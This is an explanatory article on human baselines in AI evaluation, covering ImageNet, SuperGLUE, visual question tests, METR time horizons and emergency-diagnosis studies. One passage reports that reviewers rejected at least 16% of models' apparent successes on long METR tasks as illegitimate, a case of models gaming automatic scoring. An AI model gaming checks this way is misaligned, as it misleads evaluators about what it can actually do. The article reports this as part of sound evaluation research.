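# Human-level performance as a benchmark for AI decision-making

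## What does human-level performance mean, and why did it become the yardstick?

Human-level performance is one of the oldest benchmarks in artificial intelligence. A machine reaches it when its score on a task equals that of some group of people. Researchers have applied it to games, speech, medical images and professional exams. Part of its appeal is that it gives meaning to scores that have none by themselves. For example, Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model had found a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases. Readers could make sense of that figure because physicians had managed 55%. But the term "human-level" doesn't specify who the people were, what conditions they worked under, or who decided which answers were right.

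Emergency departments decide all day whether to admit patients or send them home. If a machine made these recommendations, a hospital could judge its performance in three ways.

A hospital can compare the machine with its own staff. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, did roughly this over nearly 50,000 visits, with a model and nurses both forecasting admissions. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care*, combining the nurses' forecasts with the model's did not significantly improve on the model alone. That is a good result for the model, but both it and the nurses were forecasting what doctors would decide, so a model that predicted admission orders perfectly would also reproduce every unnecessary admission.

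A study can compare the machine's advice with what later happened to the patient. If the machine advises sending a patient home and he dies the next day of the condition that brought him in, that counts against the advice, even if most doctors would have given the same. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Admission Status, Intensive Care Requirements* (Hosseini Kasnavieh, Shaker and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of models that predict admission, intensive care and death, and reported high accuracy for each. Unlike death, admission is a doctor's decision, and intensive care is partly one, so high accuracy in predicting either may mean only that a model has learned a hospital's usual practice.

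Or the hospital can use difference-based evaluation, which examines where and how the machine's judgement differs from the doctors'. *ChatGPT-4 versus emergency physicians for walk-in ED patients* (2026), a feasibility study, found that the model agreed moderately with clinicians on diagnosis but tended towards admitting patients and ordering more tests. An accuracy figure would hide that tendency, which would matter to a hospital short of beds. Some differences favour the machine. In *Evaluating an AI Decision Support System for the Emergency Department*, Van Der Haas, Roskamp and colleagues (2026) count it as an advantage that their model always gives weighted advice on admission, even when the department is under pressure.

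A model can meet one of these yardsticks and miss another. For example, it could match the doctors' overall accuracy and still recommend sending home patients whom any doctor would have admitted.

### The terms

A human baseline is the score that a specified group of people gets on a task under specified conditions, and evaluators compare a machine's score with it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities in AI models, asks developers to report how many people took part, their qualifications and how they were recruited. It also asks for any important differences between the human test and the model's, since conditions such as time limits and practice can change human scores substantially.

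Human-level performance is a score equal to a human baseline, and a claim of it is incomplete without details of which people set that baseline and under what conditions. Superhuman performance is a score above a stated baseline on a stated task, and it implies nothing about performance on other tasks, even similar ones. Most claims of superhuman performance concern narrow tasks, which have fixed inputs and a fixed scoring rule, such as naming a diagnosis from a written record. A doctor deciding whether to admit a patient has a broader task, because she can order another test, question the patient's daughter, or wait an hour.

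Scoring also requires an answer key. People usually write it, and they don't always agree on the correct answers. *Artificial Intelligence vs Doctors in Managing Intake and Triage (ADMIT)* describes an academic emergency department with 120,000 visits a year, where doctors frequently disagree about which hospital service should take a patient and a designated physician has to decide. Answer keys also contain plain mistakes. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the pictures in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that recognition software tends to get wrong, are mislabeled.

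### Which people?

In *Machine Learning Yearning*, a handbook for engineers, Andrew Ng (2022) imagines software that makes diagnoses from X-rays. A person with only basic training gets 15% of cases wrong, a junior doctor 10%, an experienced doctor 5%, and a small team of doctors who debate each image 2%. Software with a 7% error rate would be more accurate than the first two but less accurate than the experienced doctor and the team. It could therefore be correctly described as superhuman or as below human level, depending on which of the four it is compared with.

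Ng's numbers are hypothetical, but the same thing happened with one of the field's best-known human baselines. ImageNet is a database of labelled photographs, and its annual contest required programs to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. A program had five guesses per picture and made an error only if all five were wrong. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky and colleagues (2014) compared two trained people with GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner.

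| Human reference | Pictures | Human error | GoogLeNet's error on the same pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1, after practice on 500 pictures | 1,500 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Annotator 2, after practice on 100 pictures | 258 | 12.0% | 5.8% |
| Either annotator correct | 204 | 2.4% | 4.9% |

GoogLeNet did worse than one person but made half as many errors as the other. It also did worse than the two people's combined result, which favors humans because it assumes the pair would always know which of them to believe.

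Some human baselines still rest on very few people. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 everyday reasoning and trick questions, gives a human score of 83.7%, based on nine people with no specialist knowledge. Its makers originally wrote that this beat every model they tested, the best being Claude Fable at 81.9%. A 1.8-point lead based on nine people was weak evidence for that claim, which they have since struck out.

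### What the comparison is for

The right comparison group depends on the purpose, as Ng stresses in the lecture *Understanding human level performance*. A typical professional is a reasonable choice for marking a research milestone, because outsiders can understand what it means to surpass one and the result is publishable.

Someone deciding whether a machine should replace or assist a person needs to compare it with whoever does the job now. That person may be less impressive than people debating the question assume. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, re-examined data from a study in which ChatGPT 3.5 answered 195 medical questions from Reddit. Raters judged 78% of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, compared with 22% of the answers physicians had posted. The physicians' answers averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's 211, and some of the human replies were a single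 curt line. Collins observes that tests use actual people, while arguments about replacement tend to imagine an ideal doctor. However, a physician's quick reply on a forum is a poor guide to how the same physician performs in a clinic.

In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit and colleagues (2026) object to evaluating AI as a replacement for people. They argue that much of AI evaluation rewards systems for outperforming people without human help. A hospital that plans to give its doctors an AI assistant needs to know how well the doctors perform with it, which a contest between the two does not measure.

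Engineers also compare a system with people to estimate how much of its error they can still remove. Every task has a lowest achievable error, known as the Bayes error. It is close to zero for recognising cats in photographs, but higher for transcribing noisy recordings, because some words are impossible to make out. Nobody can observe this limit directly, but if a team of doctors gets 2% of X-rays wrong, the limit cannot be higher than 2%. Engineers therefore use the best human error they can find to estimate the limit. The estimate is probably close on tasks that people do very well, such as recognising everyday objects.

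The stand-in lets them split a program's error into parts:

- avoidable bias = error on the training examples − best human error
- variance = error on new examples − error on the training examples

An engineer can reduce a large avoidable bias with something like a bigger network, and a large variance with more training data. In Ng's lecture, a program has 0.7% error on its training images and 0.8% on new ones. If the benchmark is a team of doctors with 0.5% error, the program's avoidable bias is 0.2 points, twice its variance, and the engineer should work on fitting the training images better. If the benchmark is a single experienced doctor with 0.7% error, the avoidable bias is zero, and the engineer would wrongly conclude that the program had no room to improve on the training images.

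The method becomes less useful once a program outperforms the best people, because the program's own error is then a tighter upper bound on the lowest achievable error than human error is. Ng says that progress usually slows at that point. The method hardly helps with tasks that people do badly, such as predicting the stock market.

### Ng's two objections

Ng has also argued against making the human score a target. One of his objections, in the letter *AI Versus Human-Level Performance*, is that outperforming people doesn't necessarily make a system useful. If a program has higher average accuracy than radiologists on a set of test images, hospital administrators still have to ask about safety, bias and performance on rare conditions.

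The other objection is that the answer key may reflect only one person's judgment. Ng's company Landing AI builds software that inspects products for defects, and its staff found that experts did not always agree on what counted as a scratch. Suppose one inspector writes the key, and a second labels the same photographs and differs on one in ten. The "human" score is then 90%, and, as Ng explains in *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2*, the missing 10% is disagreement between two people. A program could score 91% by learning the first inspector's habits, without detecting scratches any better than the second inspector does.

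Ng prefers to fix the answer key. If inspectors agree about scratches under 1 mm and over 3 mm but disagree about those in between, a rule that sets the cutoff at 1.5 mm will raise the human score and also improve the program. The objection is weaker when the answer key is based on better evidence than the labeller sees, such as a biopsy when the labeller has only an X-ray.

### From Turing's game to ImageNet

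People judged machines against humans before any of these tests existed. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before, so the man's success rate is in effect a human baseline.

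The game rewards resemblance to people rather than skill. In one of Turing's sample answers, the player takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 to 70,764 and gives a total that is 100 too low. A pocket calculator's instant, correct answer would reveal that it was a machine. Turing acknowledged that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection "a very strong one" but set it aside, arguing that it would not matter for a machine that could play the game well. Failing the test therefore shows little about whether a machine can think, though a pass carries some weight. Researchers still run such tests. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, ran 72,191 of them, covering 37 AI systems.

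The image-recognition claims of about 2015 set the pattern for many later ones. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) traces the rise of deep learning to the 2012 ImageNet contest, which an eight-layer neural network won by a wide margin. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, Kaiming He and colleagues (2015) reported an error rate of 4.94%, compared with 5.1% for Russakovsky's first human annotator. To their knowledge, it was the first published case of a program surpassing people on this challenge. Eckel, in *Microsoft Researchers' Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone*, announced that the system had "eclipsed the abilities of people" at the task. The researchers were more careful, writing that the result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision in general, and that machines still made obvious errors in cases trivial for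 people.

The margin was also only 0.16 percentage points, and the human score came from one person's work on 1,500 pictures. A score from a sample of that size is uncertain by about 1.1 points in either direction, so the evidence was equally consistent with a tie. Later results removed this doubt. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the contest's winning error as 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers retired the classification event.

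Russakovsky and colleagues had also compared which pictures the annotator and GoogLeNet got wrong, which was more informative than comparing their total errors. Only one of the two was wrong on 118 of the 1,500 pictures, and both were wrong on only 30. Confusing similar breeds and species accounted for 37% of the annotator's errors and 7% of GoogLeNet's. Small or thin objects accounted for about a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors and none of the annotator's.

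### What to do with the yardstick

Some researchers want to keep the human baseline but measure it better. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) complain that the meaning of "human-level" depends on the benchmark and on the people sampled, who were often chosen because they were easy to recruit. They propose a scale based on the world's population. If a fraction *p* of all people would answer a question correctly, its difficulty is −log<sub>B</sub>(*p*), with a base *B* that the researchers estimate for each ability. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. A machine's result then becomes a position within the whole range of human ability. Nobody has tested the whole world, so the researchers use a language model to extrapolate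 from groups who took tests such as PISA, the international school assessment. The best versions of the method made only small errors where the researchers could check them against known results, but for untested populations the scale relies on the language model's estimates alone.

Others would judge a machine by outcomes, meaning whether it did the job correctly, regardless of how people would have done. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) come close to this position in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. They test models on logical proofs that a computer can check step by step, without a human judge. Their example of a misleading win is o4-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model that scored about 22% on a set of hard mathematics problems, ahead of the 19% scored by the average team of human mathematicians, but consistently placed in the bottom half of the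 24 models on their proofs. Proofs suit this approach unusually well, however. It is harder to apply to a hospital admission decision, because no program can check the decision line by line and what happens to the patient afterwards depends on many other things.

A third group would study machines without using humans as the standard. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* (2021) treats human intelligence as one of many possible forms of general intelligence and warns against making it the gold standard. It expects the abilities of AI systems to remain fundamentally different from those of biological systems for the time being, so it focuses on learning which decisions are safe to leave to AI. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) similarly argues that evaluators should examine how a model produces its answers, because accuracy alone doesn't show this. This approach can describe a machine's tendencies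 in detail, but it offers little basis for judging them. A hospital that finds its model leans towards admitting patients, for example, still needs doctors' judgments or patient outcomes to determine whether that is a fault.

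## How is a human score measured, and how much does the method change it?

A human baseline is the result of an experiment. The researchers decide whom to recruit, what to pay them, how much instruction and practice to give, whether to set a time limit, which tools to allow and what form the answers will take. They also decide whether to report the average score, the best score or the score of a majority vote. Some of these choices can change the human score by more than the gap between it and the machine's score, and published papers often don't report them.

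### How SuperGLUE got its human scores

SuperGLUE is a set of ten tests of English natural-language understanding (NLU). By 2023, the best programs had beaten the human scores on six of them. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examines where those human scores came from.

Recruitment and pay varied from test to test. ReCoRD, a reading test, used 2,257 online workers, paid an average of $3.60 an hour. For six other tests, SuperGLUE paid workers $23.75 an hour, had them practise on 30 examples, and kept only those who did at least as well as the median worker. Four native speakers, whose pay is undisclosed, took MultiRC, another reading test, with an error rate of 18.2%. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay lowered some of the scores. That is plausible, but they did not rerun the tests at a higher wage.

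People also took a much shorter test than the programs did. They answered 100 of BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, about 3% of the full test, and scored 89.0%. With so few questions, that score is uncertain by about 6 points either way, so the best program's 92.4% was not clearly higher.

The reported statistic differed too. Most of the SuperGLUE human scores came from a majority vote among several people, but one was an average of individual scores. If five people each get 80% of the questions right and their mistakes are unrelated, their average is 80%, but their majority vote would be right 94% of the time. Real people tend to get the same questions wrong, so the gain is usually smaller. Luck inflates the score if only the best person's result is reported. If ten people each have an 80% chance of getting any question right, the top scorer on a 100-question test will typically get about 86.

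Some answer keys also contained mistakes. In one passage, shower gel was described as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but according to the key it is bad to wash your hair with it. Another key accepted "mass of the object" and rejected "the object's mass". A program trained on thousands of similar examples can learn a test's quirks and give the expected answer without good evidence for it, while a person who reads the passage carefully is marked wrong.

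Declerck and colleagues concluded that these comparisons could not show whether programs or people were better. Newer models have long since overtaken the programs in their study, but several of the faults persist, including small human samples, as in SimpleBench, and wrong labels, as in ImageNet-Hard. Poor documentation is also still common, and its frequency has now been measured.

### The same people, the same pictures, four scores

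Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, checked 101 papers that introduced tests of visual question answering, in which a person or a model answers a question about an image. Fifty-two of the papers reported no human baseline. Another 28 gave a human score but not the number of people tested. Only one paper mentioned a time limit for its human annotators, and only one gave the screen resolution. The original experiments may have been careful, as Kang and colleagues point out, but a reader cannot work out the methods from the papers.

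To find out how much the missing details matter, they ran their own experiment with 960 questions, 96 from each of ten existing tests. The tests offered between two and five answers per question, so the researchers cut each question to two options, which made a random guess right half the time on every test. Of the 153 people who gave the 35,136 answers, 100 took part online, 20 took part in a laboratory, and 33 answered some of the questions online with the original options restored.

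In the experiment, participants saw the image either for 80 milliseconds, which is enough to get the gist of a scene but generally too short to move one's eyes, or for as long as they liked. They read the question either only after the image disappeared or both before and after. The table gives the results for the 100 online participants, and the last column shows how many of 20 AI models scored higher.

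| Viewing condition | Image shown for | Question first shown | Human accuracy | Models above people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 ms | After the image | 66.9% | 13 |
| Cued glimpse | 80 ms | Before the image | 68.7% | 13 |
| Free viewing | As long as wanted | After the image | 75.8% | 7 |
| Guided search | As long as wanted | Before the image | 81.0% | 6 |

Seven of the 20 models therefore count as above or below human level depending on a detail that most papers omit. The strongest model, Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash, scored 93.5% and beat people in all four conditions.

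Viewing time had the larger effect, adding 8.8 points when people saw the question only after the image. Reading the question first added another 5.2 points for people who could take their time, but only 1.8 for those who had a glimpse, presumably because knowing what to look for helps little without time to look. The gap between the glimpse and guided search also varied by test, from 6.7 points on SugarCrepe, which asks people to choose between similar captions, to 24.4 on RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday scenes. Image size made a difference of only 2.7 points within the range used.

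The answer format also changed the scores. On the 192 questions for which Kang and colleagues restored the original four options, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points, depending on the viewing condition. Much of that drop occurred because a guess among four options is less likely to be right than a guess between two. A human score from a two-option test is therefore not directly comparable to a model's score from a four-option one.

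Three of the ten tests had a single published figure for human accuracy, and the new experiment came close to only one of them. For Winoground, which tests whether someone can match similar captions to the right pictures, the published figure was 89.5%, and people scored 87.5% under guided search. For MMVP, a test built around details that models tend to miss, the published figure was 95.7%, compared with 82.5% in the new experiment. For V\*, which asks about small details in large pictures, it was 98.95%, compared with 60.6%. The published scores cover the full tests in their original formats, so the comparison is approximate. But the 38-point gap on V\* is too large to be explained by the choice of questions alone. The most likely explanation is the display. Participants saw images between 2.5 and 6.7 inches wide and could not zoom in, so some details were probably too small to make out.

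For this reason, people can score higher than 81.0%. Every model correctly answered at least 32 questions that most people got wrong under guided search. For the eleven strongest models that read the image and the question together, 76% of these questions came from V\* and two other tests that often depend on fine detail. When people could view an image for as long as they wanted, they typically moved on after two or three seconds. Paid online participants have little reason to look longer, but a radiologist or a customs inspector probably would.

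### Whose mistakes do the models share?

Kang and colleagues also used the four human scores for each question to examine which viewers' mistakes a model's mistakes most resemble. They compared six dual encoders, which process the image and the text separately and choose the answer that fits the image best, with 14 autoregressive models, which feed the image and the question together into a language model. Because a dual encoder processes the image without knowing the question, it might be expected to fail where people fail after a glimpse.

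For each model and viewing condition, the researchers counted the questions on which the model was right and most people were wrong, or the reverse. They divided this count by the number expected if the model's errors had fallen at random. For SigLIP, a dual encoder with 59.5% accuracy, and the glimpse viewers, the expected count was about 430 and the actual count was about 370. The resulting ratio of 0.87 was lower than SigLIP's ratio with any other group of viewers.

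Five of the six dual encoders matched the glimpse viewers best, and the sixth matched the cued-glimpse viewers best. Of the 14 autoregressive models, eight were closest to the guided-search viewers and three to the free viewers. The other three, which were the least accurate, were closest to the glimpse viewers. Gemini-3.8-Flash was far more accurate than any group of people, but its errors overlapped most with those of the guided-search viewers.

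Accuracy explains part of this pattern. When the researchers shuffled each model's correct answers among questions of similar difficulty, all the models looked more like glimpse viewers, so the dual encoders' resemblance was roughly what their low scores predicted. Nine of the autoregressive models, including all the strongest, resembled the guided-search viewers more than their scores could explain, but the resemblance was modest. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the best match between a model and a group of viewers was about 0.4, while a single guided-search participant agreed with the others at 0.63. The results for individual models were also unstable, with only five of the 20 keeping the same best match in at least 80% of random resamplings of the questions. The difference between the two families is therefore better supported than any claim about a particular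 model. It is a difference in which questions the models miss, and models and people could miss the same questions for quite different reasons.

Having a model imitate human participants may not be an adequate substitute for testing people. Kang and colleagues asked 12 models to predict what a person would answer in each viewing condition, such as after an 80-millisecond glimpse. The models changed between 9% and 60% of their answers, but their predictions came no closer to what people had answered. Their accuracy varied by at most 3 points across the conditions, compared with 14 for people.

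The researchers recommend guided search as the standard human reference, because it is closest to how models take these tests and gave the most consistent answers. All the participants agreed on 45% of the questions under guided search, compared with 22% after a glimpse. People and models should get the same questions, options and scoring. Where fine detail matters, people should be able to zoom in, or the report should label their score as limited by the display. The report should also give the viewing time, question order, image size and resolution, viewing distance, answer format, number of people per question and how much they agreed.

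### When people disagree with the answer key

Better viewing conditions won't raise the human score on a question if most people reject its official answer. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, took 30 questions from each of ten benchmarks and put them to 240 people recruited online. The benchmarks cover everyday judgements, such as whether a remark is ironic, whether an action is morally permissible or what a character in a story believes. Each question has a single official answer.

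On average, 63.5% of participants agreed with the official answer, and on more than a quarter of the questions fewer than half did. In a revised version of the paper, which covers nine of the benchmarks, the average is 69.7%. Agreement ranged from 45% on whether a comment is supportive, which has three possible answers, to 88% on simple ethical questions.

Some of the official answers look like mistakes. One benchmark labels the comment "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but most participants thought it was supportive. Other questions have several good answers. In one, Jan searches her house because she is scared a robber could be there, and the question is why she did this. The official answer is that she "was afraid of criminals", but most participants also found it highly likely that she wanted to be safe or secure. A model could beat the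 participants just by learning the preferences of whoever wrote the answer key, as with Ng's scratch inspectors.

Participants answered on a slider from 1 to 100, which showed how often a yes-or-no answer key would misrepresent their views. In the original study, about 58% of the ratings fell between 20 and 80. The revised version also asked people how confident they were, and many were confident in a middling rating. On some questions about irony and fantasy, people split into two groups at opposite ends of the slider, both confident in their answers. Averaging the two groups would give a rating of "unsure" that hardly anyone held.

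Ying and colleagues propose comparing the spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's answers. Suppose 60% of people think a remark is ironic and 40% do not. A model that calls it ironic 95% of the time would almost always match a key based on majority vote. But its answers are much more lopsided than the population's, and a measure such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence picks this up:

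D = Σ *p* · ln(*p* / *q*)

Here *p* is the share of people who give each answer, *q* is the model's share, and the sum runs over all the answers. D is zero for a model that also splits 60–40. For the 95–5 model, it is 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.95) + 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.05), or about 0.56.

The proposal suits claims that a machine is like people better than claims that it makes good decisions. Ying and colleagues take their definition of "human-like" from Turing. If 40% of doctors would send home a patient who needs a bed, a hospital doesn't want a model that does the same 40% of the time. The researchers exclude specialised tasks such as weather forecasting from their argument, and they leave open which human biases a machine should share. They also warn that people may give different answers just because a question is badly worded, in which case matching the spread of answers would mean copying their confusion.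 For an ordinary human baseline, their data are more immediately useful for checking the answer key. If half the participants confidently reject the official answer, a researcher should look at the question again before counting them wrong.

### People as a ruler

Human scores can also measure how hard a task is. METR, a research non-profit, does this using the time a person takes to complete the task. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon can do about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, and when it succeeds it is usually several times faster than the person.

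METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a computer can score. For most tasks, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. (For two attempts of one hour and four hours, that is two hours.) A model then tries each task, typically six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the original version of the curve as:

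ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β · log<sub>2</sub>(*t*)

*p* is the chance of success, and *t* is the time a human takes. β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and for a given β, a more capable model has a higher α. When *p* is one half, the left-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is 2<sup>α/β</sup>.

METR's figures for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, give two points on the curve. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform* on LessWrong, reported that the model's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Its odds of success were therefore 4 to 1 on tasks that take a human 25 minutes and even on those that take 137 minutes. This gives a β of about 0.56, so each doubling of the human time cuts the odds by about 43%. On this curve, GPT-5 has about a 66% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour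 one.

These percentages are averages over many tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour task is therefore more likely to be one that GPT-5 always completes or always fails than one where its results vary, though the user doesn't know which kind they have picked.

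### The latest horizons, and how far to trust them

Horizons have grown so fast that METR has had trouble finding tasks long enough to measure them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the number literally. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

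METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. Its full title continues that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

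The human times are weaker evidence than the smooth curve suggests. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians who reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, note that people typically made about four attempts at each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead. These estimates are more common for the longest tasks, as Cotra points out, and those tasks matter most for the newest models.

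Even a careful measurement of how long people take may not match the time an employer has in mind. METR thinks its figures probably overestimate how long an expert would take, because the people it hires come to each task without background knowledge, as a new employee or a freelancer would. Leaving out failed attempts may bias the figures the other way, since people who gave up might have needed much longer. It also leaves no human success rate to compare with a model's, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model has reached human-level performance on two-hour tasks.

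Human time also tracks difficulty unevenly. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for models by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and estimated the relationship from the data. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted success better on data they had held back. They don't dispute the exponential growth, which doesn't depend on any assumption about release dates.

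However, the measured speed of that growth depends on the choice of tasks. After METR enlarged its task set in January, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, though the uncertainty ranges overlap (METR, 2026). The tasks are also tidier than most work, because they come with clear instructions and a scoring program and don't require negotiating with colleagues. METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ enormously, and has found that models do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

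Automatic scoring can also err in the model's favour. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises a METR report from May, in which reviewers rejected as illegitimate at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. In the same report, the best public models had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success but only 1.5 hours at 80%. The 80% figure is the better starting point for a company that needs work done reliably.

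### What a claim of "above human level" has to state

A careful claim about the strongest model in the visual experiment could be as short as this: "Gemini-3.8-Flash answered 93.5% of 960 two-option questions correctly. On the same questions, 100 paid adults in the United States averaged 81.0% when they read the question first and viewed the image for as long as they liked, without zooming in." Readers can see who the people were, what they had to do and what might have lowered their score.

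The full report should also state how certain the human score is. Here the 95% interval runs from 79.4% to 82.5%, so chance does not explain the model's lead. The report should also say how the researchers recruited and instructed the participants, whom they excluded, who wrote the answer key and how often the participants disagreed with it. Declerck and colleagues also want researchers to publish each person's answers, so that others can calculate the average, the majority vote and the best score.

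*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, also requires a justification for summarising the human results differently from the model's, for example by comparing a majority vote with a single attempt. Developers must also describe the resources that participants could use, since access to a search engine, for example, changes the test. Developers with no human baseline must explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, provide another point of reference, such as expert judgement, and describe how they obtained it.

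## In which decisions do machines now do better than people?

Simple formulas were beating trained professionals at prediction decades before anyone used a neural network for it. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl (1954) collected studies in which a professional and a formula predicted the same outcome, such as a student's grades or whether a prisoner would break parole. He found 16 to 20 such studies, depending on how strict he was about including them. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the professional or better.

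In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, Grove and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies from psychology and medicine and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than professionals on average. In Grove and Meehl's 1996 count of the same studies, the formula was clearly more accurate in 64, the professional was clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were about equally accurate in the other 64. They attributed the eight results favoring professionals to chance and to the professionals having had more information than the formula.

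These formulas were simple. A parole formula could give a prisoner one point for each favourable fact in his file. Their main advantage was consistency. A formula gives the same weight to the same fact every time, while a person weighs it differently when tired or after a run of difficult cases. Two professionals may also disagree about the same file because one is stricter than the other.

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Lewis Goldberg, 1970) showed that consistency can improve diagnosis. Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had used personality-test profiles to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he fitted a formula that imitated that clinician's judgements. Most of the formulas matched the patients' actual diagnoses better than the clinicians they imitated. The formulas contained no medical knowledge that the clinicians lacked, so the improvement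 came from applying each clinician's own rule consistently.

The arithmetic is simple if the wavering is pure noise:

accuracy of the judgements = accuracy of the judge's rule × consistency in applying it

All three terms are correlations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. If a clinician's rule correlates with the outcome at 0.5, and the clinician's judgements correlate with the rule at 0.8, the judgements correlate with the outcome at only 0.4.

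Meehl also recognized that a formula can fail when it leaves out a decisive fact. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but you learn that he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the prediction because the formula doesn't account for broken legs. The formulas in these studies also depended on people to do the interviews, run the tests and record the results. The formulas were better than people at combining information that someone had already collected, and most of the recent evidence concerns the same kind of work.

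### Diagnosis from the emergency record

A modern language model can read a doctor's notes without anyone first converting them into points. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 76 real patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The 67% that Semafor reported comes from this study.

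The model and two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) each gave diagnoses at three points in the patient's visit: at triage, when they had only the main complaint, the vital signs and a nurse's note; after a doctor had first seen the patient; and at admission. Two other doctors graded the answers. Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, notes that the graders did not know which answers came from the model.

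The table shows how often each one gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis at the first and last of these points, and how many patients each percentage represents.

| | Model (o1) | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (51 of 76) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| Admission | 81.6% (62 of 76) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

The model beat the better physician by nine patients at triage but by only two at admission, a difference well within the range of chance. Two doctors from one hospital are also a small sample for a human baseline. But o1 is an OpenAI model from 2024, and several generations of stronger models have followed it, so the study probably understates what current models could do with the same records.

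Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* describes a patient with a blood clot in the lungs who improved and then got worse. The medical team suspected that the drugs weren't working. The model found a history of lupus in the patient's records and correctly suggested that it was causing inflammation of the heart.

The emergency cases were one of six experiments. The most quoted result came from another, which used a set of written cases, called Grey Matters, on how to manage a patient. An earlier version of the model scored 89% and physicians scored 34%. The strongest objections concern this result. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique by allenlimd that also appeared as a letter on *Science*'s website, argues that the scoring rewarded long lists. One question, about a patient losing weight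 without trying, offered 19 points across 22 items. A scan of the abdomen earned one point, as did asking whether the patient could afford food, and there was no penalty for listing unnecessary tests.

Another of the experiments had a similar problem. For a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, the model proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy. The graders rated the plan "helpful", one step below the top mark, although in a hospital somebody would have to pay for those tests and the patient would have to undergo them.

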